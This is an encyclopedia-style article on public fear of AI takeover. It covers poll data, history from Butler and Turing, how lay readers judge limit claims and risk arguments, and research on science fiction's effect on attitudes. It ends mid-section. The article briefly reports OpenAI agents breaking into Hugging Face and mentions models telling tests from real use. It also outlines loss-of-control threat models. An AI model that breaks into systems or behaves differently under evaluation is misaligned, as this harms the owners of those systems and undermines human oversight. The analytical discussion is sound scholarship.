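# Public fear of powerful AI and how general readers judge technical claims about machine intelligence

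## Fear of a machine takeover, popular accounts and technical claims

Takeover fear is the fear that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will escape human control and rule, disempower or destroy humanity. Many people have it, and few of them got it from technical papers. Most got it from popular accounts, which are films, novels, news stories, books, essays and talks made for an audience without training in the field. Popular accounts also include technical claims. Some writers claim that a theorem prevents machines from equaling the human mind, and others that machines will soon surpass us and probably kill us. A lay reader, meaning a person who lacks the training to check a given claim directly, has to judge both kinds of claim. Nearly everyone is a lay reader in some part of this subject, because it draws on mathematical logic, experimental computer science and forecasting, and an expert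 in one of these fields usually has little training in the others.

### What people fear

People who say AI frightens them may fear different things. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his chief concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. He could picture "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on the interstate, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). He then brought up *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which, he said, "the robots came back and killed everybody", and added that people relate to that. It is not clear whether Theusch himself expects a machine takeover.

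People can use AI to do harm even when it works as they intend. In November 2026 three people faced charges of using AI to impersonate corporate executives and attorneys and steal about $129 million, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). If the charges are true, the software did what its users wanted. When asked to choose in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

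AI already harms people. In 2023 police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested Richard Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. Facial recognition software had matched his photo to an image of the suspect, and the police trusted the match even though Dillon told them he had been more than 300 miles away at the time. The authorities later cleared him, and in June 2026 he joined a lawsuit against the police department. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. The software's error led to Dillon's arrest, though nobody involved thinks the software wants anything.

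Researchers sort the dangers along similar lines. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence synthesis that over 100 experts helped to prepare, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The impersonation fraud would count as malicious use and the truck driver's job as a systemic risk. Malfunctions include everyday failures, such as invented facts and faulty code, and also loss of control, defined as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This requires neither hatred of humanity nor a robot government, so a person could take loss of control seriously and still find *The Terminator* implausible. On evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control but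 were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

Studies of public opinion also distinguish between these fears, with varying success. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a survey with separate groups of questions on loss of human control and the replacement of workers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, treat doomsday predictions and warnings about immediate harm as distinct narratives. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, lists job displacement, privacy violations and loss of control as the main concerns. It also reports that respondents were uncomfortable with smart locks and emotion-detecting devices because they saw them as autonomous or intrusive, which people can feel without fearing human extinction.

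These fears call for different kinds of evidence. Employment statistics can help readers assess fears of job loss, and court records can do the same for fraud and false arrest, but there is no past takeover to examine. Bengio and colleagues point out that for risks that may arise from future capabilities, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. A reader who wants to know whether fear of a takeover is reasonable therefore has to turn to technical arguments much sooner than a reader worried about job loss.

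### Turing's remark of 1951

Fear of a machine takeover is older than the electronic computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler suggested, in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, that machines were evolving much as living things do and might one day replace humans as the dominant species. He developed the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that had destroyed most of its machines. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, raised the idea on BBC radio in a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951). He gave it on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme from Manchester in which a panel debated a guest's talk.

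Turing asked his listeners to assume that intelligent machines were a genuine possibility. He thought that machine thinking, once started, would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. At some stage, he concluded, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as Butler had imagined. He also predicted that intellectuals would object because they feared for their jobs. He thought they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. In another BBC talk that year, Turing considered whether people might keep the machines subordinate by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that people would still feel greatly humbled as a species. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote".

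Historians disagree about how far Turing was joking. Either way, he made an argument, and he did not think that disliking a conclusion refuted it. The year before, he had answered people who rejected thinking machines because the prospect was too dreadful. But his argument is conditional, because he assumed intelligent machines and reasoned from there, with no such machine to observe. The age of the idea does not settle much either, since it could have lasted because each generation passes on an old story or because people who think the matter through keep reaching the same conclusion.

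### Three kinds of technical claim

Turing gave his listeners an early risk argument, which is an argument that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Popular accounts also include limit claims, which are claims that AI, or some kind of AI, cannot do something. A limit claim may rest on a proof or on an experiment, and the two need very different kinds of checking.

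A proof of impossibility covers every machine of a given type, however large and fast. In 1936 Turing proved that no computer program can decide correctly, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose has used a related theorem by Kurt Gödel to argue in popular books that human mathematicians can do something no computer can. To check a claim like this, a person needs the exact statement of the theorem, with its conditions, and enough logic to follow each step of the proof. They must also judge the step from the theorem to the conclusion about minds or machines, which is often not mathematical. Turing's theorem rules out a program that is right in every case, but not one that is right in nearly all the cases anybody cares about. It also leaves open whether people could do any better, so a writer can report the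 theorem accurately and still leave readers with a false belief about computers.

An experiment supports a more modest claim than a proof does. Researchers may give some AI systems a task, see them fail, and conclude that this kind of AI lacks an ability. To judge that conclusion, a reader needs to know which systems were tested and when, what instructions, tools and time they had, how the answers were scored, and how people did on the same task. Even a well-run test may mislead. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. Tests often overstate how useful systems will be, since they leave out much of the mess of real work. They can also miss a dangerous ability, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Unlike a valid proof, an experimental finding about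 the limits of AI can go out of date, since a failure recorded in one year's systems may be absent from the next year's.

Risk arguments and forecasts are a different kind of claim because they concern systems that do not yet exist. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi, a management scholar in Tunis and a critic of such arguments, examines two well-known examples from 2025: *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He finds that both rest on the same chain of events. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems at a growing pace, leads to superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability. The superintelligence then turns out to have aims that conflict with human survival, which El Louadi calls lethal misalignment.

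To check the chain a person has to check each link, and that takes some knowledge of how AI research speeds up, how training shapes what a system pursues, and what a very capable system could do against people who resisted it. A little probability helps too. If E stands for the explosion, S for superintelligence and M for lethal misalignment, the probability of the whole chain is

P(E) × P(S given E) × P(M given E and S).

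Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives each of these steps a 70% chance. The chain then has about a 34% chance, so someone who finds every step likely should find the conclusion less likely than not. This counts against writers who present the ending as nearly certain, but a 34% chance of such an ending is little comfort. The figure also covers only this one route, and the total would be higher if people could also lose control gradually, without an intelligence explosion. A forecast with a date can be tested by waiting, but by the time a forecast of extinction proved correct, it would be too late to act on it.

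A limit claim counts against a risk argument only if the danger requires the ability that machines are said to lack. Public debate often treats limit claims as answers to risk arguments, though they may not be. A proof that no machine can be conscious, for example, would defeat any risk argument that needs conscious machines. But the chain in El Louadi's account mentions capabilities and aims, so its defenders could accept the proof and keep their argument.

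Bengio and colleagues based their verdict on loss of control on evidence from before the strongest AI models of December 2026, which work as agents, carrying out long computer tasks alone or in teams. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the best public models succeed about half the time on checkable tasks, largely in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. AI has also proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Progress is still uneven. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that its agents finished, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given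 that would take a person two to four hours.

### Direct and indirect judgement

A person can judge a technical claim directly, by checking its evidence and reasoning, or indirectly, by looking for signs of whether the people who make it deserve trust. The distinction comes, in a narrower form, from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who asked in *Experts* (2001) how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. In what he calls direct argumentative justification, the novice has good grounds for believing an argument's premises and for thinking that they support the conclusion. In the indirect kind, the novice watches how the two experts argue. If one rebuts everything the other offers and is never rebutted in return, the novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are any good. But the performance may be a sign of greater expertise, which makes a true conclusion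 more probable. Goldman adds that quick and smooth replies are a poor sign, because skilled debaters can produce them without the knowledge. Indirect judgement in the broader sense also includes the other evidence on his list: agreement among further experts, credentials and appraisals, interests and biases, and track records.

Most of what an expert asserts is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that it belongs to the field of expertise and a novice cannot establish from personal knowledge whether it is true. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and a novice may be able to check them. For example, whether an experimenter's scoring rule was fair is usually an esoteric matter, while who paid for the experiment is exoteric. Goldman adds in a footnote that some statements are esoteric because the novice does not understand the words, while others are esoteric because the novice understands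 them but still cannot assess them. "A machine that improves itself will improve faster and faster" is plain English, but hardly anyone is in a position to say whether it is true. A good popular writer can make such claims understandable, but readers still cannot check them, and may easily overlook this after following a clear explanation.

Philosophers after Goldman have mostly recommended the indirect route. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls trying to settle the issue for oneself "extremely unpromising", because training by definition gives experts a significant edge. This seems right for whole arguments, but general readers can judge some parts of an argument directly. A reader with no computer science can notice that a 2026 claim about what AI cannot do rests on a test of systems from 2023, or that a forecast depends on three separate things all happening, although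 this falls well short of a full check.

### From popular account to judgement

Popular accounts raise or calm the public's fear of a machine takeover. The same accounts, or others that people read because of them, make technical claims that readers then have to judge. *The Terminator* offers a vivid picture of a takeover but almost no technical claims to judge. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a frightening title and a chain of reasoning behind it. A popular book on Gödel's theorem may calm the same reader by arguing that machines will never really understand anything.

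Popular accounts also supply much of the evidence for indirect judgement. Goldman mentions the novice who learns of a dispute from a second-hand story in the popular press that leaves out most of the detail. Such a novice depends on the journalist for the arguments, and usually also for the experts' names, their credentials and any sign that others disagree with them. If the journalist leaves out the critics, the novice will find it harder to judge the experts indirectly, even if everything in the story is true.

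People also don't go through the process in a fixed order. Someone may see *The Terminator* at twelve and read about an AI experiment at forty, after fearing AI for most of their life. That fear may lead them to accept an argument about AI's risks too readily, or to seize on a claim about its limits because it brings relief.

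## How many people fear AI, and what the survey questions measure

In 2026, between about a quarter and nearly three quarters of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity, depending on the poll, while only a few percent put it among the country's most important issues. Most of this spread comes from differences in the questions, so a figure is hard to interpret without the question's wording.

### The polls of September and October 2026

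On September 30, the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 38% of US adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The 73% who were concerned may include people who fear that terrorists will use AI to make a weapon, as well as people who fear an AI takeover. Many were probably thinking of human misuse, which was the greater worry for just over half of the people in the same poll. Autonomous agents were the greater worry for 33%, so at least 40% of adults were concerned about human survival without seeing AI agents as the greater danger.

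Politico's poll used stronger words. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 US adults online from September 13 to 15, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) adds that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. "Terrified" is too strong, because there is a majority only if we count the people who chose "moderate", and one of them may have had a 2% chance in mind and another 30%.

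*Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, September 18, 2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This is closer to fear of a takeover, although a machine can harm people without taking over. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported by Fortune on October 8, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control. That question was about policy, so the result is little evidence of how many people expect to lose control. A person can think aircraft inspections are very important without being afraid to fly.

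The answers a poll offers affect its results as much as the question does. In Politico's poll, 48% said AI was "good enough" and wanted development paused to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would probably choose a slowdown if a poll offered one.

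Liberals have become more worried than conservatives that AI might end humanity. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September 18 to 21 poll for *The Economist* in which 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI very serious. The gap was smaller on Politico's question, where 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. The two groups were equally likely to call it almost certain.

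Worry is also growing in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in September 2026 after a week of warnings about the technology. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that in 2023, when the government was hosting an international AI safety summit, only 18% of Britons said their first thought about AI concerned humanity's survival, while 50% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs.

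### Questions that do not mention AI

All of these are prompted questions, which name the danger and ask for a reaction. An unprompted question leaves respondents to name the danger themselves. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of extinction risks, has used one since 2022. It asks people in the United States to list three events, in order of probability, that they think "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts anyone who writes AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk, but not those who write only "technology". Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the results of five surveys of 300 people each. The intervals below follow from those figures.

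| Survey | Share naming AI | Change since the survey before | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 points | 0 to 10 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 points | −2 to 8 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 points | 3 to 15 |
| 2026 | 34% | +10 points | 3 to 17 |

The interval allows for the luck of the draw in picking 300 people. For the latest rise it is

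10 points ± 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 300 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 300) = 10 ± 7 points.

The rise is probably real, but it could be as small as 3 points or as large as 17. The increase since December 2022 is much more certain, at 27 points with an interval of 21 to 33. The Observatory also suggests, more cautiously, that awareness is now rising faster than in the previous two years, but there isn't enough data yet to show this. If awareness had grown at a constant pace since April 2024, it would have been about 28% in December 2025. The Observatory found 24%, and sampling error in the three surveys could explain the difference.

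This arithmetic treats the respondents as a random sample of the public, but the Observatory recruits them on Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. They may read more about AI than most people do, and the mix of people who sign up may have changed since 2022. Otto, who reported the December 2025 survey for the Observatory, called the method rough because some participants did not take the questions seriously and some answers were contradictory. Otto put more weight on the upward trend than on the 24% figure, which seems right. The title's "34% of the US public" claims more than the data support. "Aware" is also a doubtful word for what the Observatory counts, because a person may know the argument about AI well and still put nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic ahead of AI.

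Fewer people name AI than say it concerns them, and a British survey helps explain why. In the summer of 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain nearly the same open question and weighted the answers to match the population. It estimated that 9% would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics, and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events. When YouGov let Britons pick up to three possible causes from a list in 2023, about 17% picked AI.

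People given a list mostly picked two causes, while people given three blank spaces usually filled all three. This alone should make every cause more common in the open survey, and climate change did rise, from 38% on the list to 58%. AI fell by about half, so something else about the list must have raised AI's share. Rethink Priorities offers two guesses. People may not think of AI unprompted but find the danger plausible once somebody mentions it. Or they may think of it but not say so, because it sounds silly until a pollster's list makes it a respectable answer. If the second guess is right, unprompted questions miss some people who were already afraid, and part of the Observatory's rise could come from people who feared AI all along and have stopped being embarrassed about it.

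American figures do not fit the British pattern. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 16% of 1,128 US citizens surveyed in August picked robots or AI from a list of causes "most likely to cause human extinction". Four months later, 24% of the Observatory's participants named AI without any list. This may be partly because YouGov set no time limit, and people thinking about the next million years have more reason to worry about asteroids. YouGov's respondents also picked only about two causes each. But YouGov weights its panel to resemble the adult population, so the comparison adds to the suspicion that the Observatory's participants think about AI more than most Americans do.

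An open question with three spaces for answers also measures how people rank AI against their other fears. Someone may add AI to their list because they fear it more or because they have stopped fearing something else. Rethink Priorities found that voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to name AI most often. It suggests that these voters may have had a space free because they were much less likely to name climate change.

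### Concern, probability and priority

Since 2023 YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April of that year, 19% of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). The total had barely changed by November, when the figures were 18% and 25% (YouGov, 2023). But respondents can understand the question in two ways. They may answer "very concerned" because they think extinction is likely, or because it would be very bad even though they think it very unlikely.

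People can also say they are concerned about several dangers at once. In April 2023, nearly half of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, but YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people. Some of the concern may be about technology in general. When YouGov asked in March 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41% were very or somewhat concerned.

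Questions about probability give lower figures. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between May 29 and June 3, in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. An earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities asked people to estimate the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median answer was about 15%, and the most common was about 1%. Few people would board a plane with a 15% chance of crashing, so someone who gives that estimate for extinction could truthfully tell one pollster that it is unlikely and another that they are very concerned.

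Few voters treat AI as a top political priority, even among those who think extinction likely. Only 6% of The Argument's voters put AI among their two top issues, and in a July 2026 survey by Puck (2026), 4% called it the first or second most important issue facing the country. A quarter of The Argument's voters thought extinction likely but did not choose AI, and only about 2% thought it likely and chose AI. Most of the voters who chose AI therefore did not call extinction likely. They may have been thinking of jobs, children or data centres.

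It may not be irrational for people to expect AI to end humanity and still vote on the price of groceries. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. Others may see no point in making the danger a priority. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who brought up *The Terminator*, also told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". A few respondents may also say "likely" without having thought about the question before or believing their answer very firmly.

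Voters can care about AI without naming it as a top issue, since they can name only two. Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slowed development. Most voters told Reuters and Ipsos that the Trump administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and wanted new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). AI is a low priority for most voters, but they would probably approve if a politician acted on it.

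### Trust in the people who give the warnings

Many of the loudest warnings in 2026 came from people who run AI companies, and the public does not trust them much. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 45% of Americans had no trust in the leaders of AI companies, 29% did not have much, and only 3% had a lot. Earlier in the year, 59% had little or no confidence that US companies could develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate it, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had also become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

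Yet about half of the people in Politico's poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe it, and only 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make the products look more powerful. These results are compatible, because people can think a leader's warnings are sincere and still not trust him to handle the danger. Someone could even distrust the leaders because the warnings seem sincere, since that would mean they are building a product they think might kill everyone.

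A lay reader will find it hard to judge the leaders' warnings by their interests. A chief executive who asks for a slowdown seems to speak against his own interest, which usually makes a speaker more believable. But talk of enormous power can also attract investors, and a slowdown might help a company that is already ahead. The polls show which way people lean on this, but not whether they are right.

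### The summer's incidents and the September warnings

The autumn polls followed several months of alarming news. In July, AI agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Landymore reports that in September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, another leading AI company, and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the top US AI companies to slow down together. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the call. *The New York Times* covered the essay on September 12, and Politico's poll began the next day. President Trump resisted a slowdown, arguing that China would gain an advantage.

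To test whether the news frightened people, we would at least need answers to the same question from before and after it. The repeated questions about AI in general show little movement over the summer. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. In February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) found 71% giving much the same answer in May, and in the Associated Press poll in October, 64% called AI's development too fast. These pollsters worded their questions differently, so small differences between their results are not meaningful, but a large shift in opinion should still have been visible.

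The longer trends differ from one question to another. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and was still 52% in June 2026. Gallup found that the share who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in the year to 2026, returning almost to its 2023 level of 40%. Fear of extinction seems to have grown more steadily, though it was already growing well before the summer of 2026. The share naming AI on the Observatory's question rose from 15% to 24% between April 2024 and December 2025, and YouGov reported in 2025 that concern about AI ending the human race had increased since March of that year.

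The Observatory's author suspects that faster progress in AI, the "rogue AI summer" and the media attention it drew caused the latest rise. That is plausible, and news of agents breaking into computers might well raise fear of a takeover without changing what people think of AI in their daily lives. But the models improved, the incidents happened and the media reported all of it during the same period of most of a year, so a survey of this kind cannot separate their effects. Liberals and conservatives also lived through the same summer, so the incidents alone cannot explain why concern rose only among liberals. Trump's dismissal of the danger may have limited concern among his supporters, although the comparison goes back to 2023 and the two groups could have diverged at any time since. Pollsters also tend to ask about AI when it is in the news, so we have many measurements from alarming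 weeks and few from quiet ones.

Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of change, because the difference cannot come from sampling different people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did this with 1,241 US adults, in February and March and again between June 16 and July 19. In the full samples, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 41.9% to 39.5%, well within the margin of error. Opposition to new data centres in the respondents' own area rose by about 12 points over the same period, so the survey was able to detect a change of opinion. The second round ended eight weeks before Amodei's essay. A third round could show who became more afraid after the essay, but researchers would have to show it to some people and not to others to find out whether it was the reason.

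## What films, novels and early newspaper reports taught people to expect

Most people first learned about computers from newspapers, many of which called the machines brains. In February 1946 the US Army showed reporters ENIAC, a 30-ton machine at the University of Pennsylvania built to calculate artillery tables. It could do about 5,000 additions a second. *The New York Times* soberly reported that an electronic computer flashed answers and might speed up engineering, while a Philadelphia paper announced that an electronic brain thought faster than Einstein.

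Some scientists objected to calling computers brains. In 1946 Lord Mountbatten talked about an electronic brain in a speech to radio engineers. The physicist Douglas Hartree complained in a letter to *The Times* of London that the phrase would make laymen believe the machine could think for itself, when people had to do all the thinking beforehand. But other specialists liked the comparison. Edmund Berkeley, an early promoter of computing, called his popular 1949 book *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*. In January 1950 the cover of *Time* showed a computer in a naval cap with the question "Can man build a superman?"

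In *The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine* (1993), the computer scientist Dianne Martin compared this coverage with surveys of public attitudes. She argued that journalists' exaggerations gave people unrealistic hopes and may also have slowed the acceptance of computers at work. That is plausible but hard to show, because nearly everybody read about electronic brains in the same years, and there is no group who learned about computers without the metaphor to compare their fears with.

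Martin's title comes from a survey of about 3,000 American adults that Robert Lee carried out in 1963 and reported in 1970. Lee found two sets of beliefs. One was that computers were useful tools, and the other was that they were awesome machines that could think like people, which made them strange and a little frightening. The two sets were nearly independent, so someone who thought computers useful was about as likely as anyone else to find them awesome. *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, an article about a later Australian survey, is therefore misleading when it says that people saw computers as either tools or thinking machines. The Australians worried about job losses, dehumanization and the control that computers could have over their lives. The article suggests that attitudes may have changed since Lee's survey, but Australians may have differed from Americans all along.

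Filmmakers also took up the electronic brain, and they didn't always make it a monster. In the romantic comedy *The Honeymoon Machine* (1961), Steve McQueen plays a naval officer who uses one to win at roulette. *The Rise and Demise of the Electronic Brain* points out that the Second World War also produced radar and jet engines, but that computers were easier to portray on screen as if they could think and act.

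### The Frankenstein complex

Stories about artificial creatures that destroy people are older than computers. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave us the word "robot", manufactured workers rebel and wipe out humanity. Isaac Asimov, who began publishing robot stories in 1940, was tired of this plot. He called the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex" and wrote about robots with built-in rules, the first of which forbade them to harm a human being.

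In Asimov's *Little Lost Robot* (1947), the robot psychologist Susan Calvin wants to destroy a robot whose first rule has been weakened, and a mathematician accuses her of having a Frankenstein complex. The word "complex" implies that something is wrong with her, but the robot later tries to attack her. Calvin was right about the robot, even though old stories may well have contributed to her fear.

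*A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on science fiction and AI, describes a study in which Jenny Kitzinger interviewed scientists and policymakers and analysed documents. Kitzinger argued that science fiction gives scientists an "alibi", because they don't have to answer the public's objections if they can blame its fear on films alone.

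Many people believe that films cause the fear. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, quoted in ICDS (2018), asked whether we would fear "autonomous lethal machines" without the killer robots in science fiction. The political scientist Charli Carpenter had already doubted that films were the cause in *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013). She pointed out that American films and television also contain many harmless or admirable robots, and suggested that stories about uprisings became prominent because people were already uneasy about machines that kill. If she is right, the popularity of *The Terminator* is more a result of the fear than its cause.

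### How a story could change an attitude

Researchers have proposed several ways fiction might affect what people believe about the world. One is cultivation, the slow effect of repeated exposure. The communication researcher George Gerbner argued that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see its world as normal, and so overestimate how much violence there is around them. By the same process, someone who sees machines rebel in film after film might come to expect rebellion from any clever machine. Cultivation should produce fear only if most portrayals are frightening, and researchers disagree about whether they are. Pintér thinks dystopias dominate, but also describes work by Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues, who found 115 AIs in science fiction films and sorted them into human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers and infrastructure.

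Transportation is absorption in a story. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock proposed that it leaves people little attention for arguing with the story, so they accept beliefs they would have questioned in an essay. Transportation could work in one evening, rather than over years as cultivation does. A futuristic setting may weaken the effect. In experiments by David Rapp and colleagues, people used information from fantastic stories to answer questions about the real world, but less often than information from stories with ordinary settings.

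Familiar stories can also affect how likely a machine takeover seems, because people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. The only takeovers anyone can remember are fictional, and almost everyone can remember one. People don't need to have watched many films or been absorbed in any of them. They may know of *The Terminator* without having seen it, because other people mention it so often.

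### Reminding people of killer robots

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare people. Carpenter and Kevin Young tested this accusation in a survey experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, which they describe in an article for Good Authority. The polling firm YouGov conducted the survey in 2013, according to Pintér.

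Young and Carpenter asked respondents for their opinions on autonomous weapons and which films and series they had seen from a list of popular titles, several of them with killer robots. Half got the list before the weapons questions, so they had films on their minds when they answered, and half got it afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed the answers.

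Neither the films nor the label made a significant difference overall. In an earlier survey, Carpenter also found that support for a campaign against the weapons was the same whether or not its name included "killer robots". So the campaigners probably did not create the public's dislike of these weapons by choosing a frightening name.

The experiment could have missed a small effect. When a survey compares two groups of 500 people on a yes-or-no question, luck alone can easily produce a gap of up to

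1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 6 percentage points.

It also tested the effect of a reminder, which is very different from the effect of a lifetime of films. If most Americans already thought of *The Terminator* whenever anyone mentioned armed robots, another reminder would change little, even if the films had caused the fear.

People who had seen many of the films were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the gap was larger among those who got the list of films first. Pintér adds that people who had seen frightening series such as *The Terminator* were more likely to oppose the weapons than people who had seen hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*. This looks like cultivation, and Good Authority calls it a strong effect among science fiction fans. But Young and Carpenter varied only the order of the questions and the name for the weapons. The respondents had chosen their own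 films years before, and people who choose many films about robots at war may already have had strong opinions on the subject.

### Why science fiction fans like AI

According to the University of Delaware, 67% of Americans who often watched science fiction wanted more development of AI in March 2020, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch it. If films made people fear AI, the people who watched the most science fiction should have been the most hostile to it.

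An earlier study found the same pattern for robots. Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen and gave them a standard questionnaire on negative attitudes toward robots. People who had seen more of the films tended to have less negative attitudes, with a correlation of −0.28, so the number of films seen statistically accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes. Seeing each of three films with likeable robots, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, had a small link to friendlier attitudes. Seeing *The Terminator* had no significant link to attitudes.

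Riek and colleagues recruited nearly half of their participants at a London event where the audience dressed up and explored a warehouse before a screening of *Blade Runner*. These participants filled in the questionnaire just before entering a room with a real robot. People who buy tickets for such an evening are not typical of the public, and the researchers note that science fiction fans may like robots because they were already interested in technology.

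This is self-selection, and it can produce the whole pattern without any help from the films. Imagine 1,000 people who love technology and 1,000 who don't. Suppose that 70% of the enthusiasts and 50% of the others favour AI, and that 750 of the enthusiasts but only 250 of the others watch science fiction. Support among the viewers is then

(750 × 0.70 + 250 × 0.50) / 1,000 = 65%,

and among the non-viewers it is

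(250 × 0.70 + 750 × 0.50) / 1,000 = 55%.

In this example the films have no effect, yet their viewers are 10 points more favourable than other people. If the films did frighten people and lowered support among viewers by 5 points, viewers would still be ahead, by 60% to 55%. A survey could therefore find that science fiction fans are the most favourable group in the country even if every film they watched had made them slightly less favourable.

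One way to deal with this is to compare people who are alike in other respects. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) did so in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, using the survey that produced the 67% to 55% gap. They had questioned 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and questioned 1,205 of them again that autumn. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4 and accounted for education, income, politics, religion, respect for scientists and other differences.

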